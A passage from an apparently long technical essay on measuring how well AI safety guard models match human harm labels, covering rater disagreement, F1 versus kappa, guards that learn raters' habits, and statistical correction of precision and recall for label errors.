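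A guard's score would depend heavily on which labels the evaluator chose. The team aimed for a sample in which about half the conversations had an unsafe label. If the experts called half the conversations unsafe, the crowd's majority called 24% unsafe, including 20% that the experts also called unsafe. A guard that matched every expert label would then have a precision of 40% (20/50) and a recall of 83% (20/24) against the crowd's majority.

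### Inferring each rater's policy from old labels

It is often too late to run these tests on a published dataset, because its raters have moved on. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead infer each rater's implicit policy from the labels they have already given. The method has four steps:

1. A language model lists concepts that matter for safety, such as ammunition or a model changing the subject.
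2. Software marks which concepts appear in each item.
3. A simple model learns rules that predict one rater's labels. For example, it might learn that a rater calls an item unsafe if the text mentions drugs and the model complies. Items that match no rule count as safe.
4. The researchers compare one rater's rules with another's, or with rules learned from expert labels.

As a check, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. The rules correctly predicted 71% to 91% of labels in tests on BeaverTails and WildGuard's data, so they can leave more than a quarter of a rater's labels unexplained.

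Applying the method to DICES-350 produced evidence of several causes of disagreement. Some raters called a response unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the task was to judge the model's reply. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow the task. This mistake can't explain why the experts called so many more conversations unsafe than the crowd did, because it would increase the number the crowd called unsafe.

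Other raters objected when the model changed the subject without refusing, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions didn't specify whether they were, so the researchers attribute these disagreements to unclear policy.

They also found differences between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the model replied with friendly remarks about nature and Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. These results need some caution, because the researchers describe using all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. The researchers also acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. Clarifying a rule often means choosing whose values it should follow,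 so, as they also acknowledge, unclear policy and different values are hard to separate.

Oesterling and colleagues also had five language models label BeaverTails responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the responses. From this, they estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the 30,000-pair release could change if other people relabelled it. The estimate extrapolates a long way, from models to people and from one harm category to 14. It is still plausible, because BeaverTails crowdworkers disagreed about 18% of the time (their agreement rate was 81.68%).

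### Applying a rulebook or recording raters' own views

Teams have to decide whether raters should apply the team's rules or give their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Vidgen and colleagues used the prescriptive approach and told raters to set their own beliefs aside. Abercrombie and colleagues used the descriptive approach and kept instructions short so that the labels would reflect raters' own views.

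The case for a rulebook is strong when the labels are for testing a guard model, because the model judges harm under a written policy and its reference labels should follow the same policy. A reviewer can check each label against the rules, and disagreements come from either mistakes or gaps in the rules. The main drawback is that raters can agree perfectly when applying a bad rule. Vidgen and colleagues' kappa of 0.83 shows that raters applied the guidelines consistently, but the public might still disagree with the guidelines.

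Raters' own views are more useful for learning what different people consider harmful, including before a team writes its policy. They can reveal objections that the policy's writers overlooked, many of which a majority vote would hide. But the results depend on who takes part, and a majority of the raters may not represent the people who will use the model. Errors are also harder to identify, because a label that looks strange may be an honest opinion.

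Mixing the approaches makes disagreement hard to interpret. For example, if two Aegis raters disagree, one may have applied the risk categories while the other reported discomfort, and both would have followed the instructions.

### When a label is wrong and when one label isn't enough

Slips and misread instructions, such as judging the paracetamol question instead of the response, cause label errors that the team should correct.

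When the policy is unclear, the team has to settle the rule first. If it decides to allow overdose thresholds alongside medical advice, the four "harmful" labels become errors, and labels on similar items elsewhere in the dataset may also be wrong.

When context is missing, a single label doesn't show that the answer depends on who is asking. The team can add the context or write a rule telling raters what kind of user to assume. For example, a yes-or-no label would be usable again if raters all assumed that an ordinary member of the public was asking.

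When raters disagree because they set different severity thresholds, yes-or-no labels are the wrong format, since these labels discard the severity grades on which raters may largely agree. If the dataset keeps the grades, each developer can choose a cutoff that suits their product.

Whether a difference in values makes a label wrong depends on the dataset's purpose. If the dataset is meant to apply a rulebook, a label that breaks a clear rule is an error even if the rater sincerely disagrees with the rule. If it is meant to record raters' own views, the same label is correct, and reducing the votes to a majority label would discard it. Such a dataset should keep the individual votes, or at least the vote share, so that evaluators can compare a guard's output with how the raters split.

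## Using rater agreement as a yardstick for a guard's score

A guard's F1 of 0.86 is hard to judge without knowing how well human raters agree. It looks excellent if two people labelling the same items would score 0.83 against each other, and poor if they would score 0.97. Dataset papers rarely report the F1 between raters, but readers can estimate it from how often the raters disagree and how often they label an item harmful.

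### From agreement to F1

Treat one rater's labels as the reference and score the other rater as if they were a guard. Let *p* be the average share of items the two raters call harmful, *d* the share on which they disagree, and *a* the share both call harmful. The hits are *a*, and the false alarms and misses together make up *d*. Then:

- F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *d*), which is the usual formula with precision and recall written out.
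- 2*a* + *d* = 2*p*, because adding up both raters' harmful labels counts each shared item twice and each disputed item once.
- So F1 = 1 − *d* / (2*p*).

Raters A and B in the earlier example disagreed on 5% of responses and called 9.5% harmful on average. Their F1 is 1 − 0.05/0.19 = 0.74, the same as their agreement on harmful responses.

Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, suggest using F1 this way for tasks such as marking phrases in a text, where nobody can count all the phrases that raters correctly left unmarked. F1 can be calculated without that count, unlike kappa. They also note that kappa approaches F1 as the number of negative cases grows. If A and B labelled another 9,000 responses and both called all of them harmless, their kappa would rise from 0.71 to 0.73 and their F1 would stay at 0.74.

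Kappa and F1 can differ widely on more balanced datasets. If both raters label the same share *p* of items harmful, F1 = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − κ). A kappa of 0.50 then corresponds to an F1 of 0.60 when *p* is 20% and 0.75 when *p* is 50%.

### What the published agreement figures convert to

BeaverTails crowdworkers disagreed 18.3% of the time and called 55.4% of pairs unsafe, which gives an F1 of 0.83. This is close to their raw agreement of 82% because they called about half the pairs unsafe. If the unsafe share *p* were exactly half, 2*p* would equal 1 and the two measures would be identical.

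If ToxicChat's 96.11% figure is the agreement between two raters, they disagreed on 3.9% of messages and called about 7.2% toxic. That gives an F1 of only 0.73 between them, even though their raw agreement is far higher than for BeaverTails.

The 96.11% might instead mean that all four raters agreed on 692 of the 720 trial messages and split three-to-one or two-to-two on the other 28. Four raters form six pairs, of which three disagree in a three-to-one split and four in a two-to-two split. On average, a pair would disagree on 1.9% to 2.6% of messages, which gives an F1 of 0.82 to 0.87. Both calculations use the 7.22% toxicity rate as the raters' average, although Lin and colleagues may have computed it from majority labels.

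In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, three raters were unanimous on 84% of items in one language. Pairs of raters agreed on 89% of those items on average, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25.

One advantage of F1 is that ToxicChat's many easy messages don't affect it. If raters agreed that every message below the Perspective cutoff was non-toxic, removing those messages would lower raw agreement but raise *d* and *p* by the same factor, so F1 would stay at 0.73.

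A small trial still leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals. If ToxicChat's figure of 0.73 comes from one pair of raters, at least one of them labeled about 66 messages toxic, and both labeled 38 of those toxic. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.82.

Aegis's agreement of about 74% can't be converted at all without knowing what Ghosh and colleagues compared. Suppose that half the examples are harmful:

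- If pairs of raters agreed on safe versus unsafe 74% of the time, F1 is 0.74.
- If all three raters agreed on safe versus unsafe for 74% of examples, the average pair disagreed on about 17%, and F1 is 0.83.
- If pairs chose the same one of 15 labels 74% of the time, F1 could be anywhere from 0.74 to 1. Two raters who choose "violence" and "threat" for the same text disagree about the category but agree that it's harmful.

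A guard with an F1 of 0.80 on Aegis could therefore be above or below the human figure.

### How current guards compare

*AprielGuard* (2025), ServiceNow's report on its own guard, tests a wide range of guards on both BeaverTails and ToxicChat. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, compares six guards on the same items. Other papers report results on one of the two datasets. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) lists BeaverTails scores taken from the WildGuard paper, *RealGuard* (2026) tests Roblox's guard on BeaverTails, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives the vendor Astroware AI's own results on ToxicChat.

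| Guard | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on ToxicChat | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater (estimated) | 0.83 | 0.73, or 0.82–0.87 | |
| BeaverDam | 0.899 | | *Safety Beyond the Interface* |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 0.876 | | *RealGuard* |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, best mode | 0.865 | 0.831 | *Exstill* |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.86 | 0.63 | *AprielGuard* |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.85 | 0.81 | *AprielGuard* |
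| AprielGuard 8B | 0.84 | 0.73 | *AprielGuard* |
| HaloGuard 1.0 4B | | 0.845 | *HaloGuard 1.0* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.698 | 0.509 | *Exstill* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.71 | 0.43 | *AprielGuard* |

On BeaverTails, the best guards score a few points above the human estimate. The 96.11% agreement figure for ToxicChat is not clearly defined. If it describes pairs of raters, the best guards score well above the human estimate there. If it describes all four raters, they score about level with it.

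The guards' scores also depend on the evaluator's choices. "Strict" mode counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, and "loose" mode counts them as safe. Scores in the two modes differ by one point on BeaverTails and 18 points on ToxicChat. "Best mode" uses whichever of the two scores higher on each benchmark. The evaluator needs the labels to make that choice, so a developer deploying the guard on new traffic can't make it. Llama Guard 4's ToxicChat score differs by eight points between two papers.

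Astroware reports that HaloGuard beats the best of its rivals, which include Qwen3Guard, by 8.9 points on ToxicChat. *Exstill* reports a score of 0.831 for Qwen3Guard in its best mode, and HaloGuard's lead over that score would be 1.4 points.

Comparing a guard's F1 with the raters' kappa greatly overstates how well the guard performs. The lowest F1 on BeaverTails in *AprielGuard* is 0.65, for Google's ShieldGemma. That is above the raters' kappa of 0.63 but 18 points below their F1.

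On WildGuardTest, the best models still score higher than the human raters when kappa is converted to F1. The raters' kappa for response harm was 0.50, while GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.773. The raters' F1 would equal GPT-4's only if about 55% of the responses were harmful.

The same F1 can also come from different mixes of false alarms and misses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard for responses that, in its developers' own tests, raises false alarms on 18.3% of safe BeaverTails pairs and misses 19.4% of unsafe ones. These rates give an F1 of about 0.83, the same as a second crowdworker's. But if crowdworkers' disagreements split evenly between false alarms and misses, a second crowdworker would raise false alarms on 20.5% of safe pairs and miss 16.5% of unsafe ones, so the guard would be slightly better on safe pairs and slightly worse on unsafe ones.

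### Is agreement a ceiling?

Many researchers treat agreement between human raters as the highest score a model can reach. They reason that if people agree with each other on only 82% of items, a model can't agree with them more often than that. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made a version of this their main hypothesis in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. Their classifiers came close to the raters' agreement on three datasets and stayed below it on three others. This is consistent with human agreement being an upper limit, but it would also happen if the classifiers weren't very good.

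A guard can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other. Suppose each item has a right answer and each rater finds it 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two raters agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82% of items. A perfect guard would agree with either rater on 90% of items, because it would disagree only where that rater was wrong.

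Using a majority vote raises the limit further. A majority of three raters is right if all three are right (0.9³ = 72.9%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%). The total is 97.2%, which is also how often a perfect guard would match the majority label.

A guard can also score above 82% without being better than a rater. If it is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes, it matches the majority label on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8% of items. A guard that is right only 84% of the time would match the majority label on about 82% of items.

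These numbers are close to those for BeaverTails. If crowdworkers' mistakes were independent and equally common in both directions, an agreement of 81.68% would mean that each crowdworker was right about 90% of the time. A second crowdworker would then have an F1 of 0.83 against single labels but about 0.89 against the majority label of three crowdworkers. Qwen3Guard's score of 0.86 is between the two, so whether it beats a person depends on whether the evaluator used single labels or majority labels.

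Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that rater agreement is a ceiling on system performance. They quote six papers that assert it, but neither they nor a professional literature search service found a source that established it. They found six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the raters' agreement, on tasks such as extracting information from clinical notes. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

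This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers often measure rater agreement with kappa but system performance with F1. Some of the 20 systems may have beaten the raters only because the two metrics differ. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results aren't noise, since systems scored higher on tasks where raters agreed more. But selecting only systems that beat the raters would produce this correlation anyway, because a system needs a higher score to qualify on a task with high agreement.

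Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoid the mismatch by using the same measure for rater agreement and model performance. They simulated two raters labelling items that were each described by a single number, with higher numbers making a positive label more likely. Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple model trained on the combined labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the raters, compared with 0.58 between the raters themselves. The raters' choices were partly random, while the model always predicted the more likely label.

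The researchers then varied how random the raters were, how far their thresholds differed, whether the model's own answers were random, and how much information the model lacked. The model beat the raters in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other. It lost only when the raters used information it didn't have, and in most of those cases its own answers were also partly random.

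One realistic combination had a kappa of 0.61, close to the estimate for BeaverTails, and the model still scored above the rater benchmark. However, it had trained on labels from the same two raters who labelled the test items. A guard trained under another company's policy doesn't have that advantage.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues for a different kind of limit, set by how predictable the labels are. If raters give an item's most likely label only 60% of the time, no classifier can expect to match more than about 60% of the labels, and a score above 80% on 100 or more items is almost impossible. This is consistent with Richie and colleagues, because the limit is higher than the agreement between raters. Two such raters would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of items, so a model that reached the 60% limit would beat their agreement rate by eight points.

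Two of the six statements that Boguslav and Cohen quote are about the ability to *measure* performance, not performance itself. That version of the claim is much easier to defend, because once a guard agrees with raters more than they agree with each other, a higher score could come from more accurate labels or from reproducing the raters' mistakes more closely.

### Scoring higher by sharing the raters' habits

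The calculation above assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but raters who had the same training or misread the same instruction will often make the same ones. A majority vote can't remove these shared mistakes, and a guard can learn them.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 responses, of which 500 are harmful. The raters label all 500 harmful responses correctly, but they also label 50 harmless ones as harmful because the questions were about drugs. A guard that judges every response correctly is scored as missing 50 and gets an F1 of 0.95. Another guard makes the raters' 50 mistakes plus 30 others, half of them misses and half false alarms, and gets an F1 of 0.97 despite being wrong about 80 responses.

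*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports a similar result for brain recordings. Its models, which sorted recordings into normal and abnormal, scored above the usual agreement between experts on a dataset called TUAB. The researchers attribute this to one team having labelled TUAB, so a model could learn that team's judgement. On another dataset, where they expected more typical disagreement, their models scored near the top of the 82–88% range reported for experts but didn't clearly exceed it.

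The same effect seems to appear in guard scores. BeaverDam has the highest BeaverTails score in the table, and BeaverTails' creators trained it on their own dataset. Its score of 0.899 is close to the 0.91 that a perfect guard would get against individual crowdworkers' labels under the assumptions above. Llama Guard 2, trained under a different policy, scored only 0.718 in the same comparison. BeaverDam may be better at recognising harm, but it also trained on thousands of examples of what these crowdworkers called unsafe.

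Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model, on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 0.72, about the same as the lower human estimate. The version trained on six other datasets combined had an F1 of 0.43. Some of this gap comes from the text, because people write differently to a chatbot than on social media. The labels also differed, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from learning the raters' habits.

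*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tests two guards from NVIDIA, the company that created Aegis 2.0. Their F1 scores were 0.87 and 0.86 on Aegis 2.0's prompts but 0.51 and 0.49 on ToxicChat. ToxicChat has a different policy and far fewer harmful items, so false alarms lower F1 more. The paper also reports that training data overlaps with the benchmarks, by at least 21.3% for Aegis 2.0's prompts and 3.2% for ToxicChat. A guard trained on a test item may score above the raters just by memorizing it.

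### Making a fair comparison

A score above the human figure shows that the guard predicts the dataset's labels better than a second rater from the same pool would, if both scores use the same measure and the same kind of reference label. That's useful to a developer who wants a cheap substitute for those raters, but it doesn't show that the guard is better than they are at recognising harm.

A score below the human figure doesn't show that a guard is bad, either. Llama Guard 4's score of 0.70 on BeaverTails may reflect mistakes, a narrower definition of harm, or both. A developer whose policy is closer to Llama Guard's might prefer Llama Guard 4 to a guard with a higher score.

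If a dataset includes individual votes, the evaluator can compute the guard's F1 against each rater separately, average the scores, and compare that average with the average F1 between raters. Richie and colleagues compared their model with the raters this way. This method removes the advantage a guard gets from being scored against a majority label. If a dataset has only final labels, new raters could label a sample without seeing those labels, and the evaluator could score both the new raters and the guard against them.

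Neither comparison reveals habits shared by all the original raters. To look for them, the evaluator needs a different team to label a sample independently under the same written policy. If the guard scores higher than human raters against the original labels but not against the new ones, it probably learned the original team's habits.

The choice of the second team also matters. In DICES-350, the crowd's majority label would have an F1 of about 0.54 against the expert label. A guard with an F1 of 0.70 against the experts would score well above the crowd, but that wouldn't show how it compares with another expert.

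## Correcting precision and recall for label errors

Label errors distort a guard model's measured precision and recall. Anyone who knows how often the labels are wrong can calculate the distortion and sometimes recover the true values.

This correction only works for items that the label policy settles, because the others have no correct label to recover. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) makes a similar distinction, correcting a label if reviewers agreed on a different one and removing the item if they couldn't agree.

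### How label errors enter the formulas

The calculation needs five quantities:

- π is the true base rate.
- *a* is the chance that a harmful item has a harmful label.
- *b* is the chance that a safe item has a harmful label.
- *t* is the guard's true recall.
- *f* is the guard's true false-alarm rate.

We assume for now that, given an item's true label, the guard's mistakes are independent of the label errors. For example, the guard is just as likely to miss a harmful item that raters missed as one they caught.

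A harmful item then counts as a hit with probability *a* × *t*, because the label and the guard both have to be right. A safe item counts as a hit with probability *b* × *f*, because both have to be wrong. This gives three shares of the dataset:

- Hits: *H* = π*at* + (1 − π)*bf*
- Items with a harmful label: *L* = π*a* + (1 − π)*b*
- Items the guard flags: *G* = π*t* + (1 − π)*f*

Measured recall and precision follow directly:

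- Measured recall = *H*/*L* = [π*at* + (1 − π)*bf*] / [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]
- Measured precision = *H*/*G* = [π*at* + (1 − π)*bf*] / [π*t* + (1 − π)*f*]

Suppose 700 of a dataset's 10,000 items (7%) are harmful, roughly the rate in ToxicChat. The labels correctly mark 90% of the harmful items and wrongly mark 2% of the safe ones as harmful. The guard has the same error rates, but its errors are independent of the label errors.

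| | Truly harmful | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 567 | 4 | 571 |
| False alarms | 63 | 182 | 245 |
| Misses | 63 | 182 | 245 |
| Correct passes | 7 | 8,932 | 8,939 |

The guard's measured precision and recall are both 571/816 = 0.70. But it caught 630 of the 700 harmful items, so its true recall is 0.90. Of its 816 flags, 630 were correct, so its true precision is 0.77. Most of the 245 items counted as misses are safe items that the guard correctly let through.

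Recall drops further than precision because safe items are so common. Wrongly marking just 2% of them as harmful produces 186 false harmful labels, compared with 630 correct ones. Measured recall averages the guard's flag rate over the 630 harmful items (90%) and the 186 safe ones (2%). As long as a guard flags harmful items more often than safe ones, independent label errors can only lower its measured recall. With these error rates, they also lower measured precision unless the guard's true precision is below 17%.

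Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that also makes mistakes. They call recall "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for 1 minus the false-alarm rate. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes the same effect, where ignoring the older test's false positives makes the new test appear to miss more cases than it does.

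### What a perfect guard would score

A perfect guard has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0. Its measured precision is *a*, and its measured recall is π*a* / [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.02, the results depend heavily on the base rate:

| True base rate | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 7% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 55% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

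With these labels, a guard whose mistakes are independent of the label errors cannot have a higher expected F1 than the perfect guard. Flagging a safe item would count as a true positive only 2% of the time.

At a base rate of 7%, finding every harmful item that the raters missed would raise the cap from 0.83 to only 0.88. Removing every wrong harmful label instead would raise it to 0.95. Lin and colleagues' GPT-4 check of ToxicChat could correct only missed harmful items, not wrong harmful labels.

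Nobody has published *a* and *b* for ToxicChat, and its labels may be better than the ones in this example. But if *a* were 0.9 and *b* were 0.02, the F1 of 0.845 that Astroware reports for HaloGuard would be slightly above a perfect guard's expected score. Chance could explain a difference that small. HaloGuard could also have made some of the same mistakes as the raters.

### When the guard and the raters make the same mistakes

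Every mistake that the guard shares with the labels adds a hit. In the example, the labels miss 70 harmful items and wrongly mark 186 safe ones, and so does the guard. Its true recall stays at 0.90 and its true precision at 0.77 however much these mistakes overlap, but its measured figures change:

| How the mistakes overlap | Harmful items both miss | Safe items both call harmful | Measured precision and recall |
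|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Independent | 7 | 4 | 0.70 |
| Both struggle with safe items that look dangerous | 7 | 37 | 0.74 |
| The guard repeats half the label errors | 35 | 93 | 0.84 |
| The guard copies the labels | 70 | 186 | 1.00 |

Label errors can therefore raise a guard's measured precision and recall as well as lower them. A guard that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 1.00 on both even though nearly a quarter of its flags are wrong.

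The guard and the raters can make the same mistakes even if the guard wasn't trained on the raters' labels. In the third row, 930 of the 9,300 safe items look dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. The raters and the guard each call 20% of these harmful and make no mistakes on the other safe items. Their mistakes are independent within this group, but they share 37 false positives, compared with 4 if the same number of mistakes were spread independently across all the safe items. Medical tests can share mistakes for a similar reason. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that severe disease is often easier for every test to detect, so different tests tend to miss the same mild cases.

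*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) describes a case in which shared errors probably made a test look better than it was. The maker of a rapid COVID-19 test compared it with PCR, a laboratory test, and found that the rapid test missed 15.4% of infections. But PCR can miss an infection when the swab picks up no virus, and a rapid test using a swab from the same place will probably miss it too. Obradović estimates that if PCR catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections.

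### Working back to the true figures

If *a* and *b* are known and the mistakes are independent, the formulas can be reversed. Subtracting *bG* from *H* cancels the terms for safe items and leaves π*t*(*a* − *b*). Subtracting *b* from *L* leaves π(*a* − *b*). It follows that:

- True base rate = (*L* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)
- True recall = (*H* − *bG*) / (*L* − *b*)
- True precision = (measured precision − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

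In the example, *L* and *G* are both 0.0816 and *H* is 0.0571. The formulas correctly return a base rate of 7%, a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.77.

The base-rate formula comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease. Researchers now apply the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. By the formula, this judge would score a model that is right half the time at 60% and one that is right 90% of the time at 84%.

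The correction matters most when the raw rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those values, the formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged.

### What goes wrong when the error rates are guesses

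Few datasets come with reliable values for *a* and *b*, so an evaluator may be tempted to guess them. Here are the corrected figures for the same guard under several guesses. The second row has the true values:

| Guessed *a* | Guessed *b* | Corrected base rate | Corrected recall | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 8.0% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 7.0% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
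| 0.90 | 0.03 | 5.9% | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 7.9% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 6.3% | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Corrected precision depends mostly on *a*. Corrected recall depends on *b*, and at this base rate an error of one percentage point in *b* can push it above 1, which is impossible. An evaluator would notice that a recall of 1.06 is wrong, but could believe a recall of 0.79 that is just as wrong.

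At a base rate of 55%, the same three guesses for *b* would give a corrected recall between 0.89 and 0.91. A balanced test set therefore makes recall much easier to correct.

In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in simulations and in real medical data. Their simulations sometimes gave impossible results when the disease rate was below 10% or above 90%, even though the error rates were known. They also reanalysed a study that had tested two devices for detecting tooth decay, using visual inspection as the reference. Inspection found deep decay in about 5% of the teeth, and the corrected recalls were 1.04 and 1.09.

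For early decay, visual inspection classified 92% of the teeth as positive, although earlier studies suggested that it detected only about 80% of real cases. The formula then gave a disease rate of 120%. Evaluators can check for this problem before correcting anything, because the share of items labeled harmful has to fall between *b* and *a*. If it doesn't, at least one of the two rates is wrong for that dataset, or the sample is too small.

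The corrected value also depends on the formula used. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared the formula above with another published method on a test for abnormal cells. Recall was 0.65 before correction, 0.89 with the formula above and 0.50 with the other method. In simulations where the tests made mistakes independently, the formula above was consistently more accurate. Both methods performed poorly when the tests shared mistakes.

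Measuring *a* and *b* is better than guessing, but measuring them on a small sample doesn't help much. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried to correct its estimates of how often four language models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main results.

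Even much larger samples can leave a wide range for corrected recall. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 safe items from the example and find 40 labeled harmful. The estimate of *b* is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.7%. Over that interval, corrected recall runs from 0.84 to just above 1. With 200 safe items and four wrong labels, the interval for *b* would reach 5%, and the upper end of the recall range would be meaningless.

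The formulas also divide by *a* − *b*, or by a quantity proportional to it. If the labels aren't much better than chance, this difference is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can then widen sharply. It also notes that researchers who reuse a judge's error rates for a different model assume the rates stay the same. Taking *a* and *b* from another guard dataset requires a bigger assumption, because the raters, the policy and the items may all differ.

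We can't get *a* and *b* from rater disagreement either, because it includes items the policy doesn't settle and leaves out mistakes all the raters share.

Finally, the formulas can't correct for mistakes that the raters and the guard share. When both struggled with safe items that look dangerous, measured precision and recall were both 0.74. Even with the right *a* and *b*, the correction gives a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.82, when the true figures are 0.90 and 0.77. For the guard that repeats half the label errors, corrected recall is 1.09.

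### Estimating error rates from the disagreements themselves

Latent-class methods estimate the error rates of several imperfect tests when the true status of each item is unobserved, or "latent". Hui and Walter worked out a simple case in which people from two populations with different disease rates all take the same two tests.

Each population gives a two-by-two table of results. The four shares in a table add up to 1, so each table provides three independent numbers and the two together provide six. There are also six unknowns, namely the disease rate in each population and two error rates for each test. This is enough to solve the equations under three assumptions:

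- The tests make independent mistakes, given the truth.
- Each test has the same error rates in both populations.
- The disease rates in the two populations are different.

The equations have a second solution that swaps the sick and healthy groups. To rule it out, researchers have to assume that at least one test is better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine test, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and the tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the tine test 3.3%.

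This is encouraging, but the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study, and they can't be used to check the false-positive estimates. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their example doesn't fit that description well. Obradović lists its two skin tests among those that may share mistakes, because both depend on the body's reaction to the same substance.

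An evaluator could treat a guard and the reference labels as the two tests, and ordinary prompts and jailbreak prompts as the two populations. But jailbreaks are designed to be hard to judge, so the error rates would probably differ between the groups. Shared mistakes are an even bigger problem, because if the guard copies the labels, mistakes included, the estimated error rates are zero for both.

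Individual votes from three raters can be enough to estimate the base rate and each rater's two error rates without a second population. The votes provide seven independent numbers for those seven unknowns. But if all three raters learned to call any question about drugs harmful, the estimates will usually count those labels as correct.

Researchers can add terms for shared mistakes, but these add unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that the data may then hold too little information for a unique answer. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, cites studies in which models with different assumptions about shared mistakes all fit the data well but gave different error rates.

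Checking a model's fit doesn't reliably reveal which tests share mistakes. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same cases, and fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. The standard checks identified the right pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 50–65% of the time. The model usually overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests, with a median error of 9 percentage points.

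Newer models help if researchers already know which tests tend to make the same mistakes. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reports large but variable improvements over assuming independence in that case. When the pattern of shared mistakes had to be estimated from the data, the model often failed to converge in complex cases.

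Still, treating the reference as perfect can be worse than wrongly assuming independence. Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests and compared several latent-class models with one that treated a single imperfect test as the truth. That model underestimated the specificity of the other tests by 10 to 20 percentage points, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. The models that wrongly assumed independence were also biased, but much less. In a 1988 review, Walter and Irwig warned against assuming that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, and the same caution applies to an expert's harm labels.

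### The range that remains

Obradović's method finds all the true recall and precision values that could have produced the measured figures, given *a* and *b*, without assuming independence. For the guard with measured recall and precision of 0.70, the known error rates imply that 700 items are harmful, that 186 safe items have a harmful label and that 70 harmful items have a safe label, but they don't show which items are mislabeled.

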